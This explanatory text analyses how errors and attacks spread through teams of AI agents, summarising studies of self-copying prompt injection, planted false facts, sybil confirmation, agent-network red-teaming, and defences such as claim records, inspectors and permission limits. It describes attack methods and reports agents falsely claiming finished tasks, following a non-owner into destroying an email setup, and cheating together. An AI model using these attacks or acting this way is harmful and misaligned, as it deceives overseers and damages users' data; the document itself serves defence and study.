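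## Errors introduced on purpose

Experimenters planted many of the errors described so far, but mostly to imitate ordinary mistakes. An attacker can design an error to produce a particular outcome. When the researcher misreads Birch's price as $36, someone may notice that it's too low. An attacker who wants Birch to win the order would choose $54, which is a dollar less than Cedar's price and doesn't look like a misprint.

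The attacker can also choose where and when the error enters. For example, a false price probably does the most damage if it reaches the orchestrator before the writer starts. Finally, an attacker can add an instruction to forward the content, whereas an accidental error spreads only if agents happen to reuse it.

Xie and colleagues separate errors that arise in normal operation from those an adversary designs. Their adversary knows which agents read which others' output and has seen earlier messages, but can only supply text, such as a document or a message. It can't change the models or their hidden instructions.

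### Malicious agents, deceived agents and false sources

Suppose the report gives Birch's price as $54 when the real price is $63. The researcher may be malicious, meaning that somebody with bad intentions controls it. It would then return $54 whatever the price list contained, so asking it to check again would achieve nothing. Alternatively, a forged page may have deceived an honest researcher, which would report $63 if it saw the real list and recognised it as genuine. The false price may also be in a file that all the agents read, which is a case of common exposure.

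If one of three research agents is malicious, the other two can outvote it, but a vote can't correct an error that all three have read in the same false file.

One kind of fault can also lead to another. A deceived researcher may copy the false price into a shared file, where it misleads agents that never saw the forged page. An agent that saves an attacker's text among its own standing instructions may keep following it long after the original message is gone, and other agents will struggle to tell that agent from a malicious one.

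### How fast self-copying content grows

Content that agents keep passing on can spread like an infection if they keep meeting new partners. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of this. In each round, the agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers. Only the asker can pass the content on, and an affected agent asks in half its meetings. If every attempt succeeds, it therefore produces 0.5 new cases per round while nearly all its partners are unaffected. Suppose the agent also has a 10% chance of losing the content in each round, for example because newer material pushes it out of memory.

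One affected agent then becomes, on average, 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 affected agents after one round and 1.4^t after t rounds. Since 1.4^39 is about 500,000, a single affected agent in a network of a million grows to half the network in about 39 rounds.

This ignores saturation. As the content spreads, affected agents increasingly meet partners that already have it. If c is the share of agents affected, the share in the next round is

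c + 0.5c(1 − c) − 0.1c.

For a million agents, the two calculations give these results:

| Round | Affected agents, ignoring saturation | Affected agents, with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 29 | 29 |
| 20 | 837 | 836 |
| 30 | 24,200 | 23,700 |
| 39 | 500,000 | 339,000 |
| 50 | 20 million (impossible) | 793,000 |

With saturation, the content reaches half of the agents between rounds 41 and 42 and levels off at 80%, where new cases and recoveries balance. After 30 rounds, fewer than 3% of the agents have the content, but within another 12 most of them do. A larger population gives little protection, because reaching half of a population of one billion would take only about 21 rounds more than reaching half of a population of one million.

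The content dies out if agents recover from it faster than others adopt it. With 0.5 adoptions and 0.6 recoveries per affected agent each round, the number of cases shrinks by at least 10% per round, so a thousand cases would fall below one, on average, within 66 rounds. In Gu and colleagues' model, the content also dies out if the two rates are equal, because some of the affected agents' meetings are with partners that already have it. This condition is the random-meeting counterpart of the spectral threshold for fixed networks.

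Averages are less reliable when only one agent has the content, because it may lose the content before passing it on. If passing on and losing are independent, the chance x that an outbreak from a single agent dies out by luck satisfies

x = (0.1 + 0.9x)(0.5 + 0.5x),

which gives x = 0.11. About one outbreak in nine would therefore fizzle out, even with a growth factor of 1.4.

The model has little bearing on the supplier team, where four agents with fixed partners would reach saturation almost at once. It is more relevant to large platforms where agents belonging to different people keep meeting.

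### Three demonstrations from 2024

Gu and colleagues tested their model on simulated agents built with LLaVA-1.5, a small AI model that reads images and text. They placed a specially altered image in some agents' memories. An affected agent tended to retrieve the image, show it to its partner and produce a harmful sentence the experimenters had chosen in advance. In a simulation of about a million agents, nearly all were affected after 27 to 31 rounds.

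The paper attributes this to altering a single agent's memory, but the researchers started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 agents to save computing time. By the paper's formula, starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds. Smaller runs with 256 agents began with the image in one agent, and it reached nearly all of them within 24 rounds. An attacker who had to compromise the agents one at a time would have reached only 32 of the 256 in 32 rounds.

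In some failed attempts, the image kept spreading, but the agents that had it stopped producing the chosen sentence as the conversations changed. Counting the agents that hold a piece of content can therefore overstate how many act on it. In the same tests, ordinary text instructions did not affect any agents, so the result depended on an image that the researchers had tailored to particular models.

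In a later study, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put self-copying text into a document read by the first agent in a small GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 team, and the text spread to other agents. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history, because a single agent that failed to copy the text could stop the spread. Text that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents. But in larger teams with a shared history, non-copying text did slightly better when the attack required several agents to cooperate in stealing data, because copying gave the agents more to do.

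GPT-3.5 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, but largely by accident. GPT-4o ignored the text in 66% of the failed attacks against it. GPT-3.5 did so in only 9%, and more often copied the text incompletely or made some other mistake. A more capable model may thus be better at recognising an attack but more dangerous if it doesn't. Wrong goals involve the same tension between how likely a failure is and how severe it is.

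Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one affected agent. The text reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 in a town of 50, so five times as many agents took only a little more than twice as long. The text spread quickly at first and then slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained, as in the model with saturation. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, and when the agents' memory systems rated the text as unimportant, it died out after about three turns.

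*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the planted content was a false fact with no instruction to copy it. Five agents discussed a question in a group chat for three rounds. The researchers had altered one agent's model so that it gave a false answer, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football, as if it were ordinary knowledge, and argued for it at length. The malicious intent was the developer's, since nobody had instructed this agent to deceive the others.

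After the chat, the other agents gave the false answer to between 22% and 51% of the questions, depending on the model and the set of questions. Without a chat, the rate was at most about 5%. Insulting or harmful falsehoods spread less, at rates of 10% to 18%. Agents that know the right answer should be harder to persuade, and these three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered only 13% to 51% of the questions correctly on their own.

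On one set of questions, the false claim spread most in all three models when the agents spoke in random order. Ju and colleagues suggest that a false claim spreads more when the altered agent speaks first than when it speaks last, because the first speaker frames the discussion. The claim did spread more that way with Vicuna and Gemma, but with LLaMA 3 it spread to 38% when the altered agent spoke first and to 49% when it spoke last.

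The false facts also persisted after the conversations ended. Ju and colleagues saved the chats in a searchable store and later asked agents the same kinds of question without showing them the original discussion. The agents repeated the false answer in 18.5% to 51% of cases, although only one stored conversation in a thousand concerned the fact in question. In the contagion model, an agent that drops a claim counts as recovered, but it can pick up the claim again by searching a store like this, even after the malicious agent has been removed.

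### Self-copying text on current software

The 2024 studies used simulated towns, chats and small pipelines. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on an unmodified version of OpenClaw on an isolated network. OpenClaw is an open-source program for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack content could survive a restart, act on the host computer and send itself to other agents. Across five models and 2,250 trials, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It succeeded 82% of the time when the content arrived in an add-on package, although the results varied widely between models. A test on Hermes Agent, developed by a different team, gave comparable infection rates.

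In tests of longer chains, the content travelled up to five hops and then faded, mainly because the models changed the text as they copied it. Such drift, which distorts a news article in a telephone game, can therefore also stop an attack.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on both the success rate and how many new agents each affected agent reaches. At a success rate of 63%, if each affected agent reaches one new agent before it loses the content, it produces 0.63 new cases on average and the outbreak dies out. If it reaches two, it produces 1.26 and the outbreak grows, at least until the text degrades or no new agents are left to reach.

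### Bare claims and authoritative ones

Xie and colleagues also studied planted errors that do not copy themselves. They inserted a single false claim at the start of a job and counted how often it corrupted the team's final product. They used teams of four agents in the same six frameworks as before, with tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. They ran each combination of framework, task type and form of attack 60 times.

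A bare false claim succeeded in at most 11.7% of runs in every combination of framework and task except MetaGPT on mathematics, where the rate was 46.7%. The same claim succeeded far more often when the message presented it as authoritative or as an urgent security matter. The ranges below cover the three kinds of task.

| Framework | Topology | Presented as authoritative | Presented as a security matter |
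|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 32–52% | 33–47% |

CrewAI did much better than the others, but its star topology can't be the reason, because LangGraph is also a star and almost always failed. CrewAI's hub readily spread an error that came from its system prompt, so the framework's advantage here may come from accepting fewer claims from ordinary messages. Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage more generally to differences in how the frameworks coordinate agents and route messages.

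Ju and colleagues found that presentation had a similar effect on single models. On one set of questions, Vicuna accepted 48% of false answers when they came without support and 87% when they came with invented evidence. Gemma accepted about 96% even without support, and adding evidence made little difference.

The contagion model describes these attacks less well than a random codeword. Its typical error in the share of agents affected was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points in the codeword tests. This is a reason to be careful with the model's predictions, since a real attack depends on the task and the wording in ways that a single transmission rate can't capture.

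The high success rates also depend on the design of the test. Xie and colleagues inserted the claim at the start, where it could influence everything that followed, so inserting it later might work less well. They also didn't let the attacker react to the agents' responses, and an attacker who could adapt might do better.

### Tests on running networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. Each agent represented a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages and traded goods. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without a human request.

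In one test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. Each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent of its choice, until the message had passed through all six and returned to the first. It kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and caused over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. Because each agent forwarded the message to only one other, the number of active copies did not grow as it does in the random-meeting model, so the test does not show that such a message would spread across the whole platform.

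In another test, an attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented details that seemed to confirm the accusation. Fewer agents adopted the claim than these numbers suggest, because the agent that posted it wrote 108 of the comments itself and at least one other agent objected. The objector received more downvotes than upvotes, so the platform's reputation system worked against the correction.

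Agents that asked for confirmation weren't necessarily safer. The attacker created three accounts that contacted the same agent about an invented audit and named one another as witnesses. Because one attacker controlled all three, their agreement was no better evidence than a single account's claim. Many agents checked with these witnesses and then disclosed information about their own private conversations. One added text from the attacker to its standing instructions.

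Deception can also hide where a request came from. In another test, the attacker gave an honest agent a false reason to question a second agent. The deceived agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, collected a person's medical schedule and other sensitive details over five messages, and sent them to the attacker. The second agent saw only questions from a helpful colleague, because the deceived agent had not passed on the attacker's name or original wording.

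A few agents also showed early signs of resistance, warning others about suspicious content without being specifically instructed to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The warnings evidently spread through the same links as the attacks. But Microsoft Research does not report success rates from before and after the statement appeared, and it had no comparison network without one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

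A smaller study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), gave six OpenClaw agents more freedom, with email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted access to their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave. The failures included unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and defamatory claims that agents shared with each other.

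In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved the plan twice, the agent reset its local email setup without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agent lost access to its mail, and its owner lost the use of the account. Causing this harm required no false information, because the agent acted on the wishes of someone who had no authority to give the order.

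Agents in the study also sometimes reported completing tasks that they had not completed. A false report like this can mislead another agent as effectively as a claim planted by an attacker. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, and the fairly exposed set-up let untrusted people communicate with the agents, against OpenClaw's advice. The study therefore does not provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

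### Evidence from outside tests

There is little evidence that planted errors have spread between deployed agents outside tests. Microsoft Research mentions an early social network for agents that attracted tens of thousands of them within days and soon filled with spam and scams. This shows that attackers, or at least spammers, will use such a platform, but not that agents believed the scams or passed them on, since the spammers could have posted all of them directly.

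In the OpenAI incident that METR investigated, the agents were helping one another cheat, so it is not an example of an outsider's false claim spreading.

A real case might also be hard to recognise. In Microsoft's test with the questionnaire, each message looked like normal cooperation, and only someone who could trace the messages across several agents would have found the attacker. The owner of a single agent usually can't do that, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

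## Preventing, tracing and repairing errors

Before an error does damage, it enters a handoff, another agent accepts it, the network spreads it further, and an agent acts on it. Developers can intervene at each stage, but a remedy at one stage rarely helps at another. For example, locking an agent's email tool doesn't correct a wrong pump price in a handoff.

The simplest remedy may be to use fewer agents. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider first whether a fixed sequence of model calls could do the job without autonomous agents.

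### Better handoffs

Software can paste the manager's original request above every assignment with almost no extra work. Giving agents access to the original sources takes more work, because they have to read them, but it removed the inherited errors in Wang and Mannby's simulated chain.

A team of agents can benefit from sources even if only one agent receives them. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents either to every agent in a question-answering team, to the agents at the start, or to one agent chosen with their REPA method. Giving them to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no documents and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving them to everyone, it used 55% to 60% as many tokens, and accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with the third. The team's inputs contained no planted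 errors, so the test shows that well-placed evidence improves answers but doesn't show that it removes false claims.

False sources don't help, nor does the original request if the manager has since changed it. A full history can also do harm, as when some agents in a study by Menon and colleagues imitated the drift they had inherited.

Sun and colleagues showed, by repairing damaged handoffs, that binding constraints are safer in fixed fields than in prose. Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most effective technical investments a company can make.

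The form's certificate field needs a "could not check" option as well as "valid" and "expired". Without it, a researcher that couldn't open the register has to guess. Approval has to refer to a particular version of the report, because otherwise the writer could change a price after legal has approved the text, and the approval field would still contain "approved".

Whoever designs the form also has to foresee which fields the job will need. If the manager adds "don't tell Cedar that we are comparing suppliers", the form may have no field for that instruction. The original request should therefore accompany the form.

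### Agents that challenge and inspect

Even with a better handoff, the next agent can still accept a false claim. Huang and colleagues tested two ways to make this less likely. The "Challenger" method adds to every agent's role description an instruction to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any mistakes it finds.

The researchers tried both on Self-collab, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester solve programming problems. They made the coder faulty either by rewriting its role description or by inserting errors into its messages. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

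| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The faulty role description lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. This is the best result from one system, and it is a share of the lost performance, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the errors. With inserted errors, the same system recovered 93%.

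Programming is a favourable test because Self-collab can run its code, so a challenge can lead to a clear answer. A claim such as "Cedar is the most reliable supplier" cannot be checked by running it.

Agents may also accept a correction that was never made. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent noticed a bug and asked for a repair. The code came back with the bug still in it and a comment beside the line marking it as corrected, and the first agent approved it. Such comments misled all six systems in the study.

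An inspector that corrects messages can also damage correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain an error, and the inspector flags 90% of these but also 5% of the correct messages. It would flag 18 wrong messages and 49 correct ones, so rewriting them all could damage more messages than it repairs. In the programming test this apparently did little harm, since the score without a faulty agent barely changed. Where errors are rarer or harder to verify, the inspector should return the message with its evidence and let the sender respond.

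Each inspection also adds a model call, and challenging a request takes time. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous in context, because otherwise each agent in a long chain passes on whatever it receives. They warn that people asked to confirm too many requests start approving them without thinking. Agents should therefore ask more often when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and rarely otherwise.

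### When the checker shares the mistake

A checker adds little protection if it is wrong for the same reason as the writer. This is most likely when an agent reviews its own work, because the false claim is still in its context. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims that appeared to come from an authority, self-review kept the error out of the final product in 5.0% of runs with MetaGPT, 5.8% with AutoGen and 0.8% with LangGraph. The rate rose to between 73% and 100% when the claims had no apparent authority behind them, but most of those claims fail even without a defence.

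A second agent built on the same model has a fresh context but may have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues recommend checking with different models, but the studies of voting found that models from different companies also share many errors. Reid and colleagues also suggest that agents give their first answers without seeing the others', and that one agent argue against the majority. These measures reduce the pressure to agree but don't give any agent new evidence.

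A single false source can mislead several different models. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

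For shared files, the report recommends labeling each one with who created it and on what evidence, and giving more weight to verified files than to generated ones. If the other agents had checked such a label, they would have seen that Sonnet's file had no source. The report also recommends periodically checking facts against a source outside the network.

For the supplier team, the checker's evidence matters more than its intelligence. If the researcher found Birch's $54 price on a forged page, a stronger model that reads the same page will probably confirm it. A short program that compares the figure with a price quote from Birch's sales office would find the discrepancy.

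### A record of where each claim came from

Even a good checker doesn't help if the network carries the error past it. Xie and colleagues therefore built a software layer that controls which claims pass between agents, without changing the agents or their connections.

The layer first splits each message into its smallest checkable claims. "Birch charges $54 and has a valid certificate" becomes two. It then compares each claim with a record of the claims it has already confirmed, which also contains their sources, times and connections to one another. There are three possible results:

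- **Green:** a confirmed claim implies the new one, so it passes.
- **Red:** the new claim contradicts a confirmed one, so the layer blocks it.
- **Yellow:** the record doesn't settle the matter.

If a message contains a red claim, the layer returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the red claim and delivers the rest of the message so that the job doesn't stall.

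The developer chooses what happens to yellow claims. The mode that uses the fewest resources passes them on with a warning but doesn't add them to the confirmed record. A balanced mode looks for outside evidence only when the claim comes from a hub, and a strict mode does so for every yellow claim.

Xie and colleagues tested the three modes on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using bare false claims, authoritative ones and supposed security warnings. They compared them with self-review, with AGrail, which checks whole messages, and with a guard that checks which agent may pass work to which. These are the averages:

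| Defence | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable, error-free product | Seconds per usable, error-free product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim record, cheapest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
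| Guard on transitions | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the guard often stopped the error by stopping the job, so counting only blocked errors can make a defence look better than it is. The claim record achieved most of its benefit in the mode that used the fewest tokens. The strict mode used 2.7 times as many and raised the share of usable, error-free products from 88% to 93%.

The paper's figure of "at least 89%" is an average, and some settings fell below it. In the lowest-overhead mode, LangGraph avoided the error in only 58.3% of runs when the claim sounded authoritative. Even the strict mode protected it against false security warnings in only 76.7% of runs.

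Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the strict system at a time. When the system did not split messages into claims, 40.0% of runs ended free of the error. Without detection, 14.4% did. When the layer still detected false claims but no longer blocked or returned them, only 3.1% did, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. This last version also used the most tokens of the reduced versions, so detecting false claims without acting on them may use many tokens and achieve almost nothing.

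The layer depends on its reference source. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, but a company may not have a reliable one for the claims its agents make. If the layer consults a forged price list first, it will confirm $54 as Birch's price. It will then block a correction to the true price, $63, because the correction contradicts a confirmed claim.

Reid and colleagues recommend simpler controls during the work as well. Software can check intermediate results for implausible values and save the state of a long job at regular points, so the team can return to the last good state. They also recommend comparing the final product with the user's original request.

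### Finding where an error began

If the board receives a report that recommends the wrong supplier, someone has to find out where the mistake entered before they can prevent a repeat.

People tracing an error first need complete logs. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context, and giving every running copy of an agent a separate identity. They also recommend recording how each agent interpreted what it received, because two agents can attach different meanings to the same message.

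Even a complete list of actions may not show which job each action belonged to. Suppose the sender is handling the pump report and a catering contract at the same time. The log contains an approval from legal and an email to the board, but nothing that links either to one of the jobs. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if logs don't record which delegation an action belonged to, more than one assignment will fit the same log. (In the paper's own example of six actions, the two supposedly different assignments turn out to be identical, but the general proof doesn't depend on it.)

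One remedy is to label each action, as it happens, with the delegation that led to it, and to record which delegations led to others. A session number isn't enough, because one delegation may run through several sessions when agents retry a step or create sub-agents. This labeling works only if all the tools report through a common gateway, and it doesn't show whether an action was a mistake or an attack.

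With good logs, an investigator can compare each agent's input with its output. If the price list contains $63 and the researcher's findings contain $36, the error began with the researcher. If the price list itself is wrong, the investigator has to look outside the team. When an error persists in every later message, the investigator can check the middle message, discard the half of the log that can't contain the first bad message, and repeat. Finding the first bad message among 16 then takes about four checks. This method fails if agents repair the error and then make it again.

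Replaying the job can show whether a suspicious message affected the result. The investigator corrects that message, leaves everything before it unchanged and runs the later steps again. Because models' outputs vary from run to run, one replay is weak evidence. If the report recommends the wrong supplier in 18 of 20 replays with the original message and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the message probably caused the failure. Each replay takes as much computation as the steps it repeats. It also has to use a simulated email tool so that it doesn't send the report to the board.

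*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, sorts failures from more than 1,600 logs into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents and poor verification of the task. Reid and colleagues cite it as finding that about one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. The taxonomy helps developers decide what to improve, but investigators still have to find the step that went wrong in a particular failure.

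Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether models can find that step in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. Newer models may well do better, but the gap shows that identifying the agent at fault can be much easier than identifying which of its messages to correct.

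REPA, a method developed by Yu and colleagues, takes a different approach to finding faults. It compares a faulty run with a healthy run of the same task and scores how much each agent's work has deteriorated. It then subtracts the deterioration that the agent's inputs would explain. Suppose a researcher agent returns nothing, so a writer agent can't write its report. Both get the maximum deterioration score of 1, so comparing their scores doesn't show where the fault began. If REPA has learned that a failed researcher normally causes a deterioration of 0.9 in the writer, it reduces the writer's score to 0.1, while the researcher's stays at 1.

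REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Simply comparing each agent's outputs found it 43% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 23%. In a separate test, the researchers disabled one or two agents and then restored the instructions of at most one. Accuracy was 17% before the repair and 31% when REPA chose the agent to restore, close to the 32% of a healthy team.

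These faults were unusually easy to see because the disabled agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer. A researcher's report of $54, by contrast, looks like a normal answer. The method also needs a fault-free run for comparison, which a company may not have for a job it has done only once. The results support subtracting inherited damage before assigning blame, but they don't show that REPA could find a subtle error in ordinary work.

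### When neither agent made a mistake

Suppose the handoff to the writer is a form with a field called "price". The researcher copies $55 for Cedar from the suppliers' price lists, which exclude sales tax. The writer multiplies this by 200 and tells the board that the pumps will cost $11,000, which is within its limit of $11,500, but 10% tax brings the bill to $12,100.

Comparing each agent's inputs with its outputs reveals no error, because the researcher copied the price correctly and the writer multiplied it correctly. Replays don't isolate a single cause either, because the report would have been right if the researcher had added "before tax", if the writer had asked what the price included, or if the field had been called "price before tax".

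Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure diffuse causation, in which the harm comes from a combination of reasonable actions and so can be attributed only to the agents together. That seems right about blame, but the error can still be repaired in a specific place. If the developer renames the field, every later researcher and writer will understand it the same way. Correcting only this researcher would leave the field ambiguous for the next one.

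If a benchmark allowed only one responsible agent and one decisive step, an investigator would have to choose between the researcher and the writer. A log of each agent's interpretations would be more useful here. It might contain "price = list price before tax" for the researcher and "price = total cost" for the writer, and software or a person could notice the mismatch before the report went out.

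### Limits on harm

Some errors will get past every check. Narrowing permissions at each handoff can limit what an agent can do with them. The orchestrator may have access to the company's whole email system, but it can allow the sender to send only one email to the board, with one version of the report, within the next hour. The writer gets no email access.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this narrowing for every delegation, and would also limit which permissions some agents may pass on. This would limit the damage from what security engineers call a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. If the writer asks the sender to email the board, the request shouldn't count as proof that the writer had the right to make it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action.

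Narrow permissions slow work down, because agents have to stop and ask when a job needs more access than expected. They also can't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. For example, an agent allowed to send the board a single email can still put a false report in it.

Agents that create other agents need further limits. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on the number of sub-agents, automatic expiry and a shutdown signal that each agent passes to all the agents it created. Otherwise, sub-agents may keep working after someone has stopped their orchestrator.

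A cap on the number of agents treats a harmless search agent the same as one that can spend money. Wang's *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proposes a shared risk budget that agents use up only when they gain the power to do irreversible harm. Agents may create as many helpers as their computing budget allows, as long as the helpers work in a sandbox, where they can't cause such harm. Before a helper leaves the sandbox, a controller estimates an upper limit on the chance that its action will be harmful and deducts this from the risk budget.

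Suppose the manager accepts a 1% chance of harm for the whole job, and each external email carries a risk of at most 0.2%. The controller can then approve up to five emails. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk stays at or below 1% even if the failures are related. A sub-agent can't copy the budget, so if the one sending the emails creates two helpers, it has to divide its remaining share between them.

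The limits have to hold for the actions that agents actually choose. Suppose half of all emails carry no risk and the other half carry 0.4%. An estimate of 0.2% per email is correct on average, but if the orchestrator passes only the risky half to the sender, five emails could add up to 2%, twice the budget. A monitor's risk score must therefore account for how the orchestrator selected the action.

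Wang also shows what can happen if authority spreads without such a budget. In the simplest version of the model, every agent with authority causes harm with the same small probability and may give authority to some of the helpers it creates. If that probability is 0.1% and the number of helpers with authority varies randomly around its average (following a Poisson distribution), the formula gives these results for a tree with no depth limit:

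| Average number of helpers that each agent gives authority to | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 1.5 | 58% |

If an agent creates ten helpers, these averages mean giving authority to 5%, 10% and 15% of them. So a small change in how freely agents pass on authority can matter more than making each agent safer. Above an average of 1, the tree may never stop growing, in which case even a tiny risk per agent eventually produces harm.

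Wang has proved the budget's guarantee but tested the idea only in synthetic simulations. The guarantee's main assumptions could fail in practice. There is no established way to certify that an email carries a risk of at most 0.2%, and a sandbox may leak, as the isolation of OpenAI's agents did in the incident METR investigated. Growing trees of agents also seem rare so far, judging by He's coding sessions.

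Someone also has to answer for the harm that remains. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full, non-transferable liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

Between these points, each agent would check the work of the agents it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The manager's agent would not have to inspect every sub-agent, but it would have to trust that the reports were true, since a signature only proves who made them.

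An AI agent can't pay damages itself, so in practice a company or an insurer would have to back its promise. That could give the company a reason to use better checks. Compensation wouldn't help much when the harm is hard to value or can't be undone, such as when the board has already read an email. The second choice, stopping to ask, is more useful for actions that could cause such harm.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that strong guarantees are expensive and take time, which could leave poorer users with unchecked agents. They suggest requiring minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions, and skipping the full procedure for short, routine tasks. The liability scheme is a proposal, and they report no experiment showing how agents or companies would respond to it.

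Reid and colleagues recommend capping each human reviewer's workload and suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers can't keep up, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop a job, because they provide little oversight if they can only approve requests.

### The supplier team with better protection

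The supplier team doesn't need all of this for an order of about $11,000. A claim-by-claim record with outside verification would probably take more effort than it saved, and a single agent could do most of the work. If the company keeps the team, a few changes would address the main problems.

| Problem | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher misreads Birch's price as $36 | The writer can open the price lists | Tested by Wang and Mannby with invented facts |
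| A forged page gives Birch's price as $54 | A program compares it with a quotation from Birch | A recommendation to check outside sources, without a direct test |
| The legal condition drops out of a handoff | The condition has its own fields, and the manager's request travels with them | Fixed fields tested by Sun and colleagues on synthetic tasks |
| The writer asks the sender to email the board early | The sender's permission covers one approved version | Proposed by Tomašev and colleagues and recommended by Reid and colleagues |

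The last change probably brings the most benefit for the effort. The company can program the email tool to refuse to send any message to the board unless legal's own system contains an approval of that exact file. A few lines of ordinary code would enforce the condition, regardless of what the agents had written to one another.

The report can still be wrong even with the lock. Legal may approve a report that wrongly lists Birch's price as $54, because lawyers check contracts and claims, not pump prices. That mistake has to be caught before the lawyers see it, either by the writer, who has access to the price lists, or in the comparison with Birch's quotation.
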